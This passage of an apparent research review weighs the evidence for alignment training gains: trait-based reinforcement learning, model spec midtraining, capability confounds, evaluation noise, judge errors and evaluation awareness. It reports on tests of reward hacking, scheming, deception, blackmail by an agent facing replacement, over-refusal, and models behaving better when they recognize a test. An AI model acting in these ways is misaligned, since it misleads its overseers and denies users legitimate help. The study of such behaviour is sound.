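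Kutasov and colleagues got better results by improving the answers in the training data, while in the sycophancy experiment the choice of training objective mattered more than the data. The two results are probably compatible. Claude Sonnet 4 can write a thoughtful answer to an ethical dilemma and then improve it. The sycophancy experiment used a 2-billion-parameter model, whose own answers are likely to be much poorer training data, and the agents weren't allowed to use a stronger model's answers.

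Carrying over is a weaker result in Chen and colleagues' study than in Kutasov and colleagues'. When Chen and colleagues audited a method for reducing deception, they used Petri to generate new situations designed to elicit deception. Kutasov and colleagues' audits covered a wider range of misbehaviour, so a method could pass Chen and colleagues' audit and fail theirs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a method that fixes one failure could cause another without lowering its score, so they scored ten kinds of behaviour together in the larger experiments.

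## Do alignment gains survive a comparison with an equally resourced baseline?

Two studies from 2026 compare new alignment training with baselines stronger than an untrained model, and both still report gains. OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's training data with conversations that reward good behaviour. The model did better on 44 of 53 tests than one trained with the same computing power. The other study, on model spec midtraining, found a large lead over a strong baseline on one model. The lead was small on a second model and disappeared once the baseline had much more data.

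### Replacing 5% of the training data

Earlier research found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave much more widely. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested whether good behaviour spreads similarly. They had a language model write conversations that each combined one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or openness to correction, with one of twelve domains, such as health, law or engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response.

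Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained two copies of one model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. The baseline trained only on OpenAI's standard mixture of data. For the second copy, they replaced 5% of that mixture with the trait conversations. Adding the conversations instead would have made the second copy's training longer, which alone might have improved it. They compared the two models at the final training step, so they could not pick a favourable checkpoint.

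On new conversations about seven of the traits, the score rose from 40.6 to 60.7 out of 100. These come from the same distribution as the trait conversations, so an improvement was likely. The 53 other tests came from many researchers and cover deception, health advice and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), among other things. The trait model did better on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across the 53. After a correction for the number of tests, it was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3.

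The two models had equal compute, and the baseline's extra 5% was standard training. Trait conversations improved these scores more than the same amount of standard data did, but the comparison didn't test them against another safety method.

### Training on health conversations alone

In a stricter experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues limited the trait conversations to health and tested the model on other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 points. The largest gain they single out was on coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, where the score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. The 3.7-point gain on a test of general misalignment could easily have been due to chance.

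They also ran the reverse experiment, leaving out every health and science conversation, and the model still improved on health tests. Overlap in subject matter therefore can't explain the gains.

The tests are unfamiliar only relative to the 5%, since the other 95% of the training data may well have included similar tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues also acknowledge that the traits and the tests may share deeper features. For example, admitting uncertainty about a diagnosis and refusing to fake a passing test both take a kind of honesty. They see this overlap as part of their hypothesis that a few broad tendencies affect many kinds of behaviour. The experiment supports that hypothesis, but it provides less evidence about failures unrelated to the fifteen traits.

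### The same conversations with a different reward

The difficulty and realism of the trait conversations evidently don't explain the trait model's gains on their own. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This model showed no significant gain over the baseline on any of ten representative tests, while the trait model was significantly better on seven.

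The two rewards still differ in how specific they are. Criteria written for each conversation probably give a model more information about its answer than a generic standard of helpfulness does. A control with equally specific criteria for something unrelated to the traits, such as clear writing, would show whether this specificity matters.

This control also makes luck a less likely explanation. The paper reports no repeated training runs, and its error bars cover only variation between test samples, so one lucky run could have raised many scores at once. But three separately trained models with trait rewards beat the baseline (one with every domain, one with only health, and one without health and science), while the model with the generic reward did not. If the baseline had been unlucky, the generic-reward model should have beaten it too.

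### Refusals

Some of the gains might come from the trait model refusing more often. On the alignment tests, it refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chats, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%.

To see how much this mattered, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models on only the prompts both had answered. The trait model scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by 11.0 points on average, and they conclude that refusals don't explain the gains. But seven of the 20 are in-distribution tests of the trained traits, and the average gain was 19.9 points on those and 6.1 on the other 13. The table shows some of those 13.

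| Test | Refusals, baseline (%) | Refusals, trait model (%) | Gain where both answered (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 3.4 | 1.7 | +21.8 |
| Users' emotional reliance on the model | 7.0 | 40.0 | +12.6 |
| Medical questions | 0.7 | 8.5 | +7.8 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5 | 30.6 | +7.2 |
| Scheming | 27.3 | 37.4 | +0.2 |
| Deception in the model's written reasoning | 11.5 | 17.7 | −0.3 |

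The coding result is the most convincing, because the trait model refused less often and still cheated less. The gains on scheming and on deception in written reasoning disappear when refusals are excluded. Those gains still have some value, since refusing can be the right response to a situation that invites deception, but refusing 8.5% of medical questions is harder to defend.

The comparison leaves out every prompt that the trait model refused, which is a weakness because those may be the prompts on which it would have behaved worst (or best).

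### Tests built from real conversations

The trait model might also have become better at recognizing tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests use data from real conversations with OpenAI's products, which should look less like a test. The trait model did better on 14 of them, with an average gain of 3.6 points.

That is good evidence that the improvement isn't confined to artificial prompts. But the average gain over all 53 tests was 9.1 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37, roughly three times the gain on real conversations. Some of the difference could be due to evaluation awareness, the choice of behaviours, or higher starting scores on the real conversations, which would leave less room to improve. The 3.6-point gain on real conversations is probably the better guide to how much the training would help ordinary users.

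### Resistance to harmful prompts and fine-tuning

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested how easily each model could be pushed into bad behaviour. When they added a prompt asking for misleading medical guidance, the baseline's average score on five health and mental-health tests fell by 25.1 points and the trait model's fell by 11.9. Both models responded about equally to a prompt asking for careful guidance, so the trait model hadn't just become worse at following instructions. The two models again had equal compute, so the comparison is fair.

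For harmful fine-tuning, they used a different baseline, a model that had not yet gone through any reinforcement learning. They trained both this model and the trait model to give bad medical advice. The table gives the drop in each score.

| Test | Drop before reinforcement learning (points) | Drop with the trait model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health advice) | 35 | 31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 30 | 21 |
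| General misalignment | 36 | 8 |
| Questions about the model's goals and preferences | 46 | 7 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | 27 | 16 |

The trait model kept much more of its good behaviour outside health. But it differs from the other model in two ways, because it went through reinforcement learning and because 5% of that training rewarded the traits. Let $d_P$ be the drop for the model before reinforcement learning, $d_S$ the drop for a model with standard reinforcement learning, and $d_T$ the drop for the trait model. Then

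$$d_P-d_T=\underbrace{(d_P-d_S)}_{\text{reinforcement learning in general}}+\underbrace{(d_S-d_T)}_{\text{the trait conversations}}$$

On general misalignment, $d_P-d_T$ is 28 points. Nobody measured $d_S$, so the trait conversations might account for all of that difference or none of it. OpenAI could have measured $d_S$ by fine-tuning the baseline it already had from the main experiment on the same bad advice. In a blog version of the paper, Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that further work must separate the two effects.

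### Model spec midtraining and deliberative alignment

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) compared its method with another kind of safety training, which OpenAI's study didn't do. A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. Developers usually train a model to follow its spec by fine-tuning it on example conversations, but the same examples can fit more than one lesson. A model that learns to prefer cream cheese to Brie might generalise to favouring affordable things, American things, or only cream cheese.

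Midtraining adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model reads many synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. The model then trains on the example conversations. In a toy experiment, Li and colleagues trained two models on different documents and then on the same conversations about cheese. One came to prefer affordable items in areas such as art and transport, and the other endorsed more pro-American political opinions.

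Their safety experiment used scenarios like the blackmail honeypot, in which an agent about to be replaced could do harm, for instance by leaking data. The fine-tuning data contained only short chats, so the test was out-of-distribution relative to that data.

The stronger of Li and colleagues' two baselines comes from deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in 2024. This method trains a model to reason through a written safety policy before answering, first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues used a version of only the first stage, so the full method might have done better.

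*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the measurements on the released models. The table gives both sets of misalignment rates.

| Model | Training | Li and colleagues (%) | Baines and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Starting model | 68 | 67.4 |
| | Deliberative-alignment baseline | 48 | 47.9 |
| | Midtraining and fine-tuning | 5 | 3.3 |
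| Qwen3-32B | Starting model | 54 | 50.9 |
| | Deliberative-alignment baseline | 14 | 14.0 |
| | Midtraining and fine-tuning | 7 | 10.7 |

The method looks about equally effective on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 when each is compared with its starting model. Its lead over the baseline, however, is more than 40 points on Qwen2.5 but only 7 on Qwen3, or 3.3 in the repeat measurement, so most of the improvement on Qwen3 was available without midtraining.

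### What it means that the baseline caught up

The midtrained models were also trained on 41 million tokens of documents that were not in the baseline's training data. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by varying the amount of fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Midtraining beat fine-tuning without the reasoning examples at every size. On Qwen3, however, the deliberative-alignment baseline caught up at the largest sizes, where both methods had misalignment rates near zero.

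A lead measured in points has to shrink as both rates approach zero, even if the method stays just as useful. The shrinking lead here therefore may not be another vanished gain like the one in ERM++, where careful ordinary training caught up with specialized methods. Suppose, as an invented example, that the baseline's misalignment rate is 50% with 1,250 examples and is inversely proportional to the amount of data, and that midtraining always makes each example count ten times. The lead would then be 45 points with 1,250 examples (50% against 5%) and 4.5 points with 12,500 (5% against 0.5%).

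| Fine-tuning examples | Baseline (%) | With midtraining (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 12,500 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 80,000 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Midtraining's lead over the deliberative-alignment baseline almost disappears, but it still needs much less data. Li and colleagues report that midtraining achieves a similar result with roughly a tenth of the baseline's data on Qwen3 and about a fortieth on Qwen2.5.

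The saving is smaller if the documents count as data too. If 8,000 examples with midtraining match 80,000 without it, the method replaces 72,000 examples with 41 million tokens of documents. It uses less text overall only if the examples average more than about 570 tokens. A developer might still prefer it, because documents about a spec may be easier to produce than good demonstrations.

The test was also saturated on Qwen3. Both models almost never misbehaved on it, but one could still be much safer than the other in harder situations. Li and colleagues say that harder tests are needed, and that midtraining might not add much when a model gets a lot of reasoning training. The Qwen3 result is best described as a gain in efficiency on this test, and even that depends on one training seed. It is unknown whether midtraining produces a safer model when data is plentiful.

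### Other tests of midtraining

Baines and colleagues ran their own experiments with a better control, a model trained on the same number of tokens of unrelated text. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven deciding rules. On the other two, midtraining on documents about the charter raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain therefore survived a matched baseline, but compliance was still far from complete.

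The gain was also fragile. When the fine-tuning examples were consistent with both following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew, the midtrained model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% after Baines and colleagues changed 2% of the examples to favour the cheapest crew. Real training data may well contain that proportion of conflicting examples.

They repeated this with Li and colleagues' method on Qwen2.5. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the spec, the misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining, compared with 65% without it. When 20% did, the midtrained model was as misaligned as the starting model. Midtraining gave some protection against a small amount of bad data, but much less than the headline result suggests.

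Baines and colleagues also repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They used a two-way comparison, like the one for style transfer, to measure whether midtraining and fine-tuning together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. The combination clearly did in six of twelve cases and marginally in a seventh, but the added effect was small and inconsistent. Most of their experiments used a single seed, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

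OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested training on documents that were mostly fictional scenarios in which an AI chooses between a good and a bad action. One model was trained on 340 million tokens in which the AI behaves well, another on the same amount in which it behaves badly, and a third went without this training. All three then had reasoning training. On tests of agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. On chat tests, the first two models scored about the same, and both matched or beat the third.

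If OpenAI had used only the third model as a baseline, it might have credited the stories about good behaviour with an improvement that stories about bad behaviour also produced. But the experiment didn't include safety fine-tuning, so it doesn't test the combination that worked for Li and colleagues. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) did combine the two stages, in Gemini 3 Flash, and reports that the chat fine-tuning instilled the intended traits robustly in unfamiliar situations.

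### General capability as a confounder

Equal compute doesn't guarantee equal capability. If a new method also makes a model better at reasoning, its safety scores may rise for that reason alone. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety tests track general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests and standardized them in a matrix $B$, with one row per model. They then found the weighting $v$ of the tests along which the models differ most, and used it to give each model a single capability score. A test's capability correlation is the rank correlation between these scores and the safety scores $s$:

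$$c=Bv,\qquad r=\operatorname{corr}(c,s)$$

If $r$ is close to 1, more capable models nearly always get better safety scores. The results ranged widely.

| Test | What it measures | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
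| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. TruthfulQA therefore correlated with capability at least as strongly as a typical capability test did. Ren and colleagues call presenting such capability gains as progress in safety "safetywashing".

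A high correlation with capability across models doesn't prove that capability caused a particular gain. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Its correlation with accuracy across models is about 0.96, but it may still isolate the effect of a new calibration technique on a single model.

Later studies suggest that the relation between capability and safety depends on the test and the set of models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that models with more knowledge completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety). The correlation between one safety measure and a knowledge test fell from 0.85 on their first nine models to 0.16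 on twenty.

A low correlation with capability doesn't make a test useful, either. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with simulated users, half of whom rewarded harmful answers. Larger models took advantage of these users less when playing a therapist but more when giving general advice. Most of the existing safety tests in the study did not predict which models would go wrong, including tests that Ren and colleagues had found to be largely independent of capability.

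### Could capability explain OpenAI's gains?

OpenAI's trait model also improved on capability tests. Its score rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on graduate-level science questions and from 23.4% to 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. Both gains were statistically significant, while smaller or noisier gains in competition mathematics and instruction-following were not. Jagadeesh and colleagues present these results as evidence that the training does not reduce capability. However, part of the alignment gain could also come from the model being better in general.

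Capability is unlikely to explain all of the trait model's gains. The model also improved on MACHIAVELLI and on a test of sycophancy, and more capable models tended to do worse on these tests in Ren and colleagues' data. Those correlations come from much older models and may have changed since. Capability is a more plausible explanation for the gains on the health tests, which were especially large in factual accuracy.

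Jagadeesh and colleagues adjusted for capability in a separate analysis of 13 OpenAI models and found that alignment scores were still correlated, but they didn't adjust the trait model's own gains. Capability scores for the model trained with the generic reward would help. If that model improved as much as the trait model at science and coding but not in alignment, capability is unlikely to explain the trait model's alignment gains. Another check, similar to effective robustness, would be to plot alignment against capability for checkpoints of the baseline and see whether the trait model scores higher on alignment than a baseline of equal capability would.

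## How much of a measured safety gain is noise or measurement error?

If a model's misalignment rate falls from 8% to 5% on 200 test prompts, the improvement could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to +7.8 percentage points, and it accounts only for which prompts happened to be in the test. A second training run, a different judge, or a model that recognizes the test could each move the result by several points, and testing more prompts wouldn't remove these sources of error.

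### Sources of variation

| What varies | How to measure it | Do more prompts reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | Compare scores across prompts | Yes |
| Repeated answers to one prompt | Ask each prompt several times | Yes |
| Training seed | Train again with new seeds | No |
| Tuning search | Repeat the whole search | No |
| Judge | Grade the same answers with other judges and with people | Only the judge's random errors |

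Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the first two. If $A$ is the score for one answer, $x$ the prompt and $\epsilon$ the randomness in the answer, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(A)=\operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb E_\epsilon[A]\big)+\mathbb E_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon(A)\big]$$

The first term exists because some prompts are harder than others, and the second because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Averaging many answers to each prompt removes the second term but not the first.

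### The interval for 8% and 5%

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the prompts in a test as a random sample from all the prompts it could have contained. A rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts then has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 prompts for each rate, the standard error is 1.92 points for a rate of 8% and 1.54 points for 5%. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1.92^2+1.54^2}=2.46$ points, so the 95% interval for the 3-point drop is $3\pm1.96\times2.46$, or −1.8 to 7.8 points, which includes zero. If the measured rates were still 8% and 5%, the interval would exclude zero with about 520 or more prompts for each rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 8% to 5%, a researcher needs about 1,060 for each.

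If both models answered the same prompts, a paired comparison is usually more precise. On 200 prompts, the rates correspond to 16 failures before training and 10 after. Let $b$ be the number of failures that training fixed and $c$ the number of new ones. Then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac1n\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If training fixed nine failures and introduced three, the interval for the gain is −0.4 to +6.4 points. If it fixed six and introduced none, the interval is +0.6 to +5.4. The difference between the same two rates can therefore be significant or not, depending on how many individual prompts changed in each direction.

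Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) found in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that commonly used safety datasets typically have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often test on a subset of 40 to 159. With 150 prompts, a measured rate of 50% has an interval from 41.7% to 58.3%.

They also rechecked a result from the paper that introduced deliberative alignment, which reported that OpenAI's o1 was better than existing models at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. On 250 harmless prompts, o1 responded correctly to 92.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 88.8%, but the difference is not significant ($p\approx0.12$). The public data alone couldn't support the claim, although OpenAI's larger internal datasets did.

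### Would a second training run repeat the gain?

The interval for 8% and 5% applies to two particular models, and retraining with new seeds would produce somewhat different models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the misalignment rate between training runs of one recipe. With a single run of each recipe, the standard error of the difference between the recipes is

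$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{prompts}}^2+2\tau^2}$$

If $\tau$ is 2 points, the interval around the 3-point gain widens to −4.3 to +10.3. Even with unlimited prompts, it would span −2.5 to +8.5. The usual error bar leaves out $\tau$, and one run isn't enough to estimate it.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small language models on ordinary instruction data, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then gave every model the same 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. The typical effect of a seed is smaller, since part of even this gap comes from randomness in the answers. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so the main finding doesn't depend on the seed.

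Accuracy can also vary widely with the training seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained one model to reason in Greek three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The usual error bar for their test would be ±3.4 points. They built five new training datasets to fix an apparent loss of accuracy before finding that every difference they had interpreted was smaller than the gap between seeds. They estimate that detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40 runs per training recipe, but that estimate relies on a standard deviation from only three runs.

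Even a precisely measured safety gain can change when the model is retrained with a different seed. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), retesting the same model changed a measure of stereotyped answers by 0.013 points, while the effect of the training on that measure ranged from 0.57 to 1.24 points across three training seeds.

Some gains are clearly larger than this noise. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that its safety training reduced a small model's sensitivity to prompt templates from 23.8 (±2.4 across three seeds) to 11.9 (±1.0). But Wang points out that when every seed is tested on the same prompts, the spread across seeds doesn't include the luck in the choice of prompts.

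### Five answers are not five observations

Most safety studies of attacks on language models use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, but chatbots normally sample their answers. Beyer and colleagues warn that a model that looks safe under greedy decoding may still give harmful answers a significant fraction of the time when deployed, and they suggest sampling several answers per prompt.

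Answers to the same prompt tend to agree, so each extra one adds less information than a new prompt would. Suppose a model answers each of $n$ prompts $m$ times. Each answer's score has variance $v$, and two answers to the same prompt have correlation $r$. The sum of the $m$ scores for one prompt has variance $mv+m(m-1)rv$. Dividing by $m^2$ for the prompt's average, and by $n$ for the average over prompts, gives

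$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{v}{nm}\big[1+(m-1)r\big]$$

If all $m$ answers to each of $n$ prompts were independent, the variance of the mean score would be $v/(nm)$, where $v$ is the variance of a single answer's score. A correlation of $r$ between answers to the same prompt multiplies that variance by $1+(m-1)r$. With five answers per prompt and $r=0.5$, this factor is 3, so 1,000 answers to 200 prompts give about as much information as 333 independent ones. The same problem arises when a test asks several questions about one text. Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error on one reading test three times as large.

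In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) treat repeated answers to the same prompt as independent in their significance tests. They started with a model that had no safety training and fine-tuned versions of it on 500 helpful and 500 safety examples, with answers written to follow one of four ethical "constitutions". For some versions, the safety examples covered only harassment or only illegal activity. They then tested each version on 240 harmful prompts, with five answers to each, and their tests count all 1,200 answers per version.

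This doesn't undermine the main result. The original model gave harmful answers 92.1% of the time, and the worst of the narrowly trained models did so 35.8% of the time. Even if each prompt counted only once, the margin of error on that 56-point drop would be about 7 points.

It does matter for the ranking of the constitutions. Among the models trained only on harassment examples, the consequentialist one had a harmful rate of 18.5% and the virtue-ethics one 22.0%. The paper describes the consequentialist model as significantly the safest. The table applies the paper's test to these two rates under different values of $r$.

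| Correlation between answers ($r$) | Loss of information ($1+4r$) | Equivalent independent answers per model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,200 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 857 | 0.08 |
| 0.33 | 2.3 | 514 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 240 | 0.35 |

The correlation is certainly above zero, since the virtue-ethics model's harmful rate ranged from 1% to 44% across categories of harm. But the test also doesn't account for both models having answered the same prompts, and a paired comparison would probably make the difference more precise. The two errors shift the p-value in opposite directions, so the correct value could be above or below 0.05.

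Del Pinal and colleagues also give each model's rate a confidence interval from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of prompts at random from the original set and recalculates the rate. This correctly keeps each prompt's five answers together. Bootstrapping the difference between two models in the same way would show whether that difference exceeds sampling noise for these prompts. It wouldn't show whether the models would rank the same after retraining, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

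Repeated tests of the same trained model can also make an interval too narrow if they are counted as independent. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained an image generator five times on data without unsafe images and tested each version with five generation seeds. The published interval for the unsafe rate is 16.7% to 18.8%, about as wide as 25 independent measurements would give. But training seeds account for 55% of the variance, so an interval that allows for this would be roughly 16% to 20%, or somewhat wider because there were only five training runs. That is still below the 21.5% to 22.1% for generators trained on data with a few unsafe images, so the conclusion holds.

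### Many tests at once

OpenAI compared its trait-trained model with a baseline on 53 tests. If the training had changed nothing, 53 tests at the 5% level would still produce two or three significant differences on average. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results that a researcher calls significant. For $M$ tests and a limit $q$, it works as follows:

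1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}\le\dots\le p_{(M)}$.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)}\le kq/M$.
3. Call the tests with the $k$ smallest p-values significant.

Here is an invented example with six tests and a limit of 5%.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold ($k\times0.05/6$) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.008 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.017 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.025 | Yes |
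| 4 | 0.031 | 0.033 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.042 | No |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0.050 | No |

The third result counts as significant even though it misses its threshold, because the fourth meets its own. Without correction, five results would be significant. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/6, would leave only one. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

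The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the researchers made, including unreported ones. For this reason, the software library *evalci* (2026) applies it to all pairs of models. The correction can't fix p-values that ignore variation between training seeds, because all the gains from one lucky run may remain statistically significant after it is applied.

### Errors by the judge

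Suppose a judge flags a share $s$ of the truly harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones. If the true harmful rate is $p$, the measured rate is

$$\hat p=ps+(1-p)f$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both models, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by $s-f$, so an imperfect judge makes the gain look smaller. A false gain can appear when the judge's error rates differ between the models. Suppose both models give harmful answers 6% of the time and the judge catches 80% of those. If it wrongly flags 3.4% of the baseline's harmless answers and 0.2% of the new model's, the measured rates of harmful answers are 8% and 5%. Safety training could cause this by teaching a model to phrase its answers in ways the judge recognizes as safe.

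Beyer and colleagues found that errors by an automated judge accounted for most of a measured safety gap between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge rated o1's responses safe on 87.5% of harmful prompts and Claude's on 78.9%, a significant difference ($p\approx0.004$). Human graders rated them safe on 92% and 90%, which is not a significant difference ($p\approx0.38$). The judge had underestimated Claude's safety by 11.1 points and o1's by only 4.5.

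In a larger study, Beyer and colleagues had two popular judges grade 5.27 million answers from 25 models under ten kinds of attack. The gap between the judges' results varied by up to 24% across models and 25% for specific attacks. They didn't have human grades for these answers, so they know that at least one judge was wrong but not which one.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much judges contribute to the uncertainty in an average safety score. With three judges and 141 answers, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and judges' disagreement about particular answers for another 16.7%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. In the paper's safety and political-ideology examples, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead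 of one of each would roughly halve the safety score's standard error.

These figures apply to a single score, but a comparison between models can be more reliable. If one judge is equally strict with both models, much of its strictness cancels out of the difference. The cutoff for calling an answer misaligned can also matter less in a comparison. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), moving the cutoff from 50 to 90 changed the misalignment rates but not the pattern before and after fine-tuning.

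*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model, so any difference must be error. This is a useful check on the error bars, but it can't detect a judge's bias towards the new model's style, because both sets have the same style.

### Training with one judge and testing with another

A model trained on one judge's scores may learn to score well with that judge in particular. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, guarded against this with two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini. Both scored agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3 on 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. Plaut trained models on preferences derived from one judge's scores and had the other judge grade them on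 tasks left out of training, then swapped the judges' roles and averaged the results.

The experiment tested whether safety training survives later training for helpfulness. If $S$ is the safety score after safety training alone, $H$ the score after helpfulness training alone, and $SH$ the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training, the share that persists is

$$\frac{SH-H}{S-H}$$

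On average, 84% of the safety gain persisted. With the stronger of two training settings, a bootstrap over tasks, two judges and three seeds gave an interval of 79% to 90%. This covers the sources of variation much better than an error bar over prompts, although two judges and three seeds are few.

The judges disagreed enough for the precaution to matter. On the same runs by untrained models, Qwen scored GPT-4.1 slightly higher on safety than the smaller GPT-4.1 nano (1.77 against 1.67), while GPT-5 mini scored GPT-4.1 clearly lower (1.34 against 1.72).

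Testing with a second judge rules out gains that depend on the first judge's quirks, but not errors that both judges share. Both were language models following the same written instructions, so they may well have made some of the same errors. Plaut also didn't grade the models with the judge used to train them. Doing so would have shown how much of the apparent gain was specific to that judge.

### Better tests and the case for imperfect ones

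In one experiment by Beyer and colleagues, an attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on reasonable choices of prompt format, numerical precision and filtering. Some of that range is probably chance, since they used only 100 prompts. They recommend that researchers use larger datasets, stop using ad hoc subsets, compare attacks at equal effort and document technical details. They also recommend using several judges, checking some of the judges' grades by hand (about 100 for a new method), and always reporting refusals of harmless requests alongside safety. They think reviewers will have to enforce these rules.

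They also give the case for small datasets, which make research faster and affordable for universities, and are enough when the effect is large. They are right about large effects. If a harmful rate falls from 60% to 20% on 50 prompts, the interval for the drop is about 22 to 58 points. Imperfect judges may also be the only practical way to grade so many answers, and they are improving.

Another argument, that machine learning has progressed despite flawed measurements, is little help to somebody deciding whether to trust one safety method. Image generation, for example, did advance rapidly while researchers criticized its standard metrics, but a field can progress even if many of its individual claims are wrong.

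The last objection is that capable models may adapt their answers to mislead researchers, and better datasets and judges may not reveal this. Beyer and colleagues suggest that the field might need to examine models' internal workings instead.

### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness can imitate a safety gain even with unlimited prompts and a perfect judge. Let $w$ be the share of test runs in which a model recognizes the test, $a$ its misalignment rate in those runs, and $u$ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

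$$wa+(1-w)u$$

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If training raises recognition from 20% to 50% of runs and changes nothing else, the measured rate of misbehavior falls from 8% to 5%, even though the model still misbehaves 10% of the time when it takes a situation to be real.

Awareness of being tested probably explains only part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's good scores, since the model still compared well with earlier models when researchers suppressed its signals of recognizing a test.

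More realistic prompts reduce the false gain but don't eliminate it. The false gain equals the increase in $w$ multiplied by $u-a$, so halving recognition both before and after training would cut it from 3 points to 1.5 in the example. The more realistic scenarios in Petri 2.0 roughly halved stated awareness with little change in most models' misbehaviour. This is mild evidence that awareness had not been lowering measured misbehaviour much, though a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

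Prompts from real conversations, such as those OpenAI used for its trait model, go further. But few ordinary conversations give a model the chance to blackmail someone or sabotage research, so researchers still have to stage those situations.

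## What should a paper show before it claims robustness?

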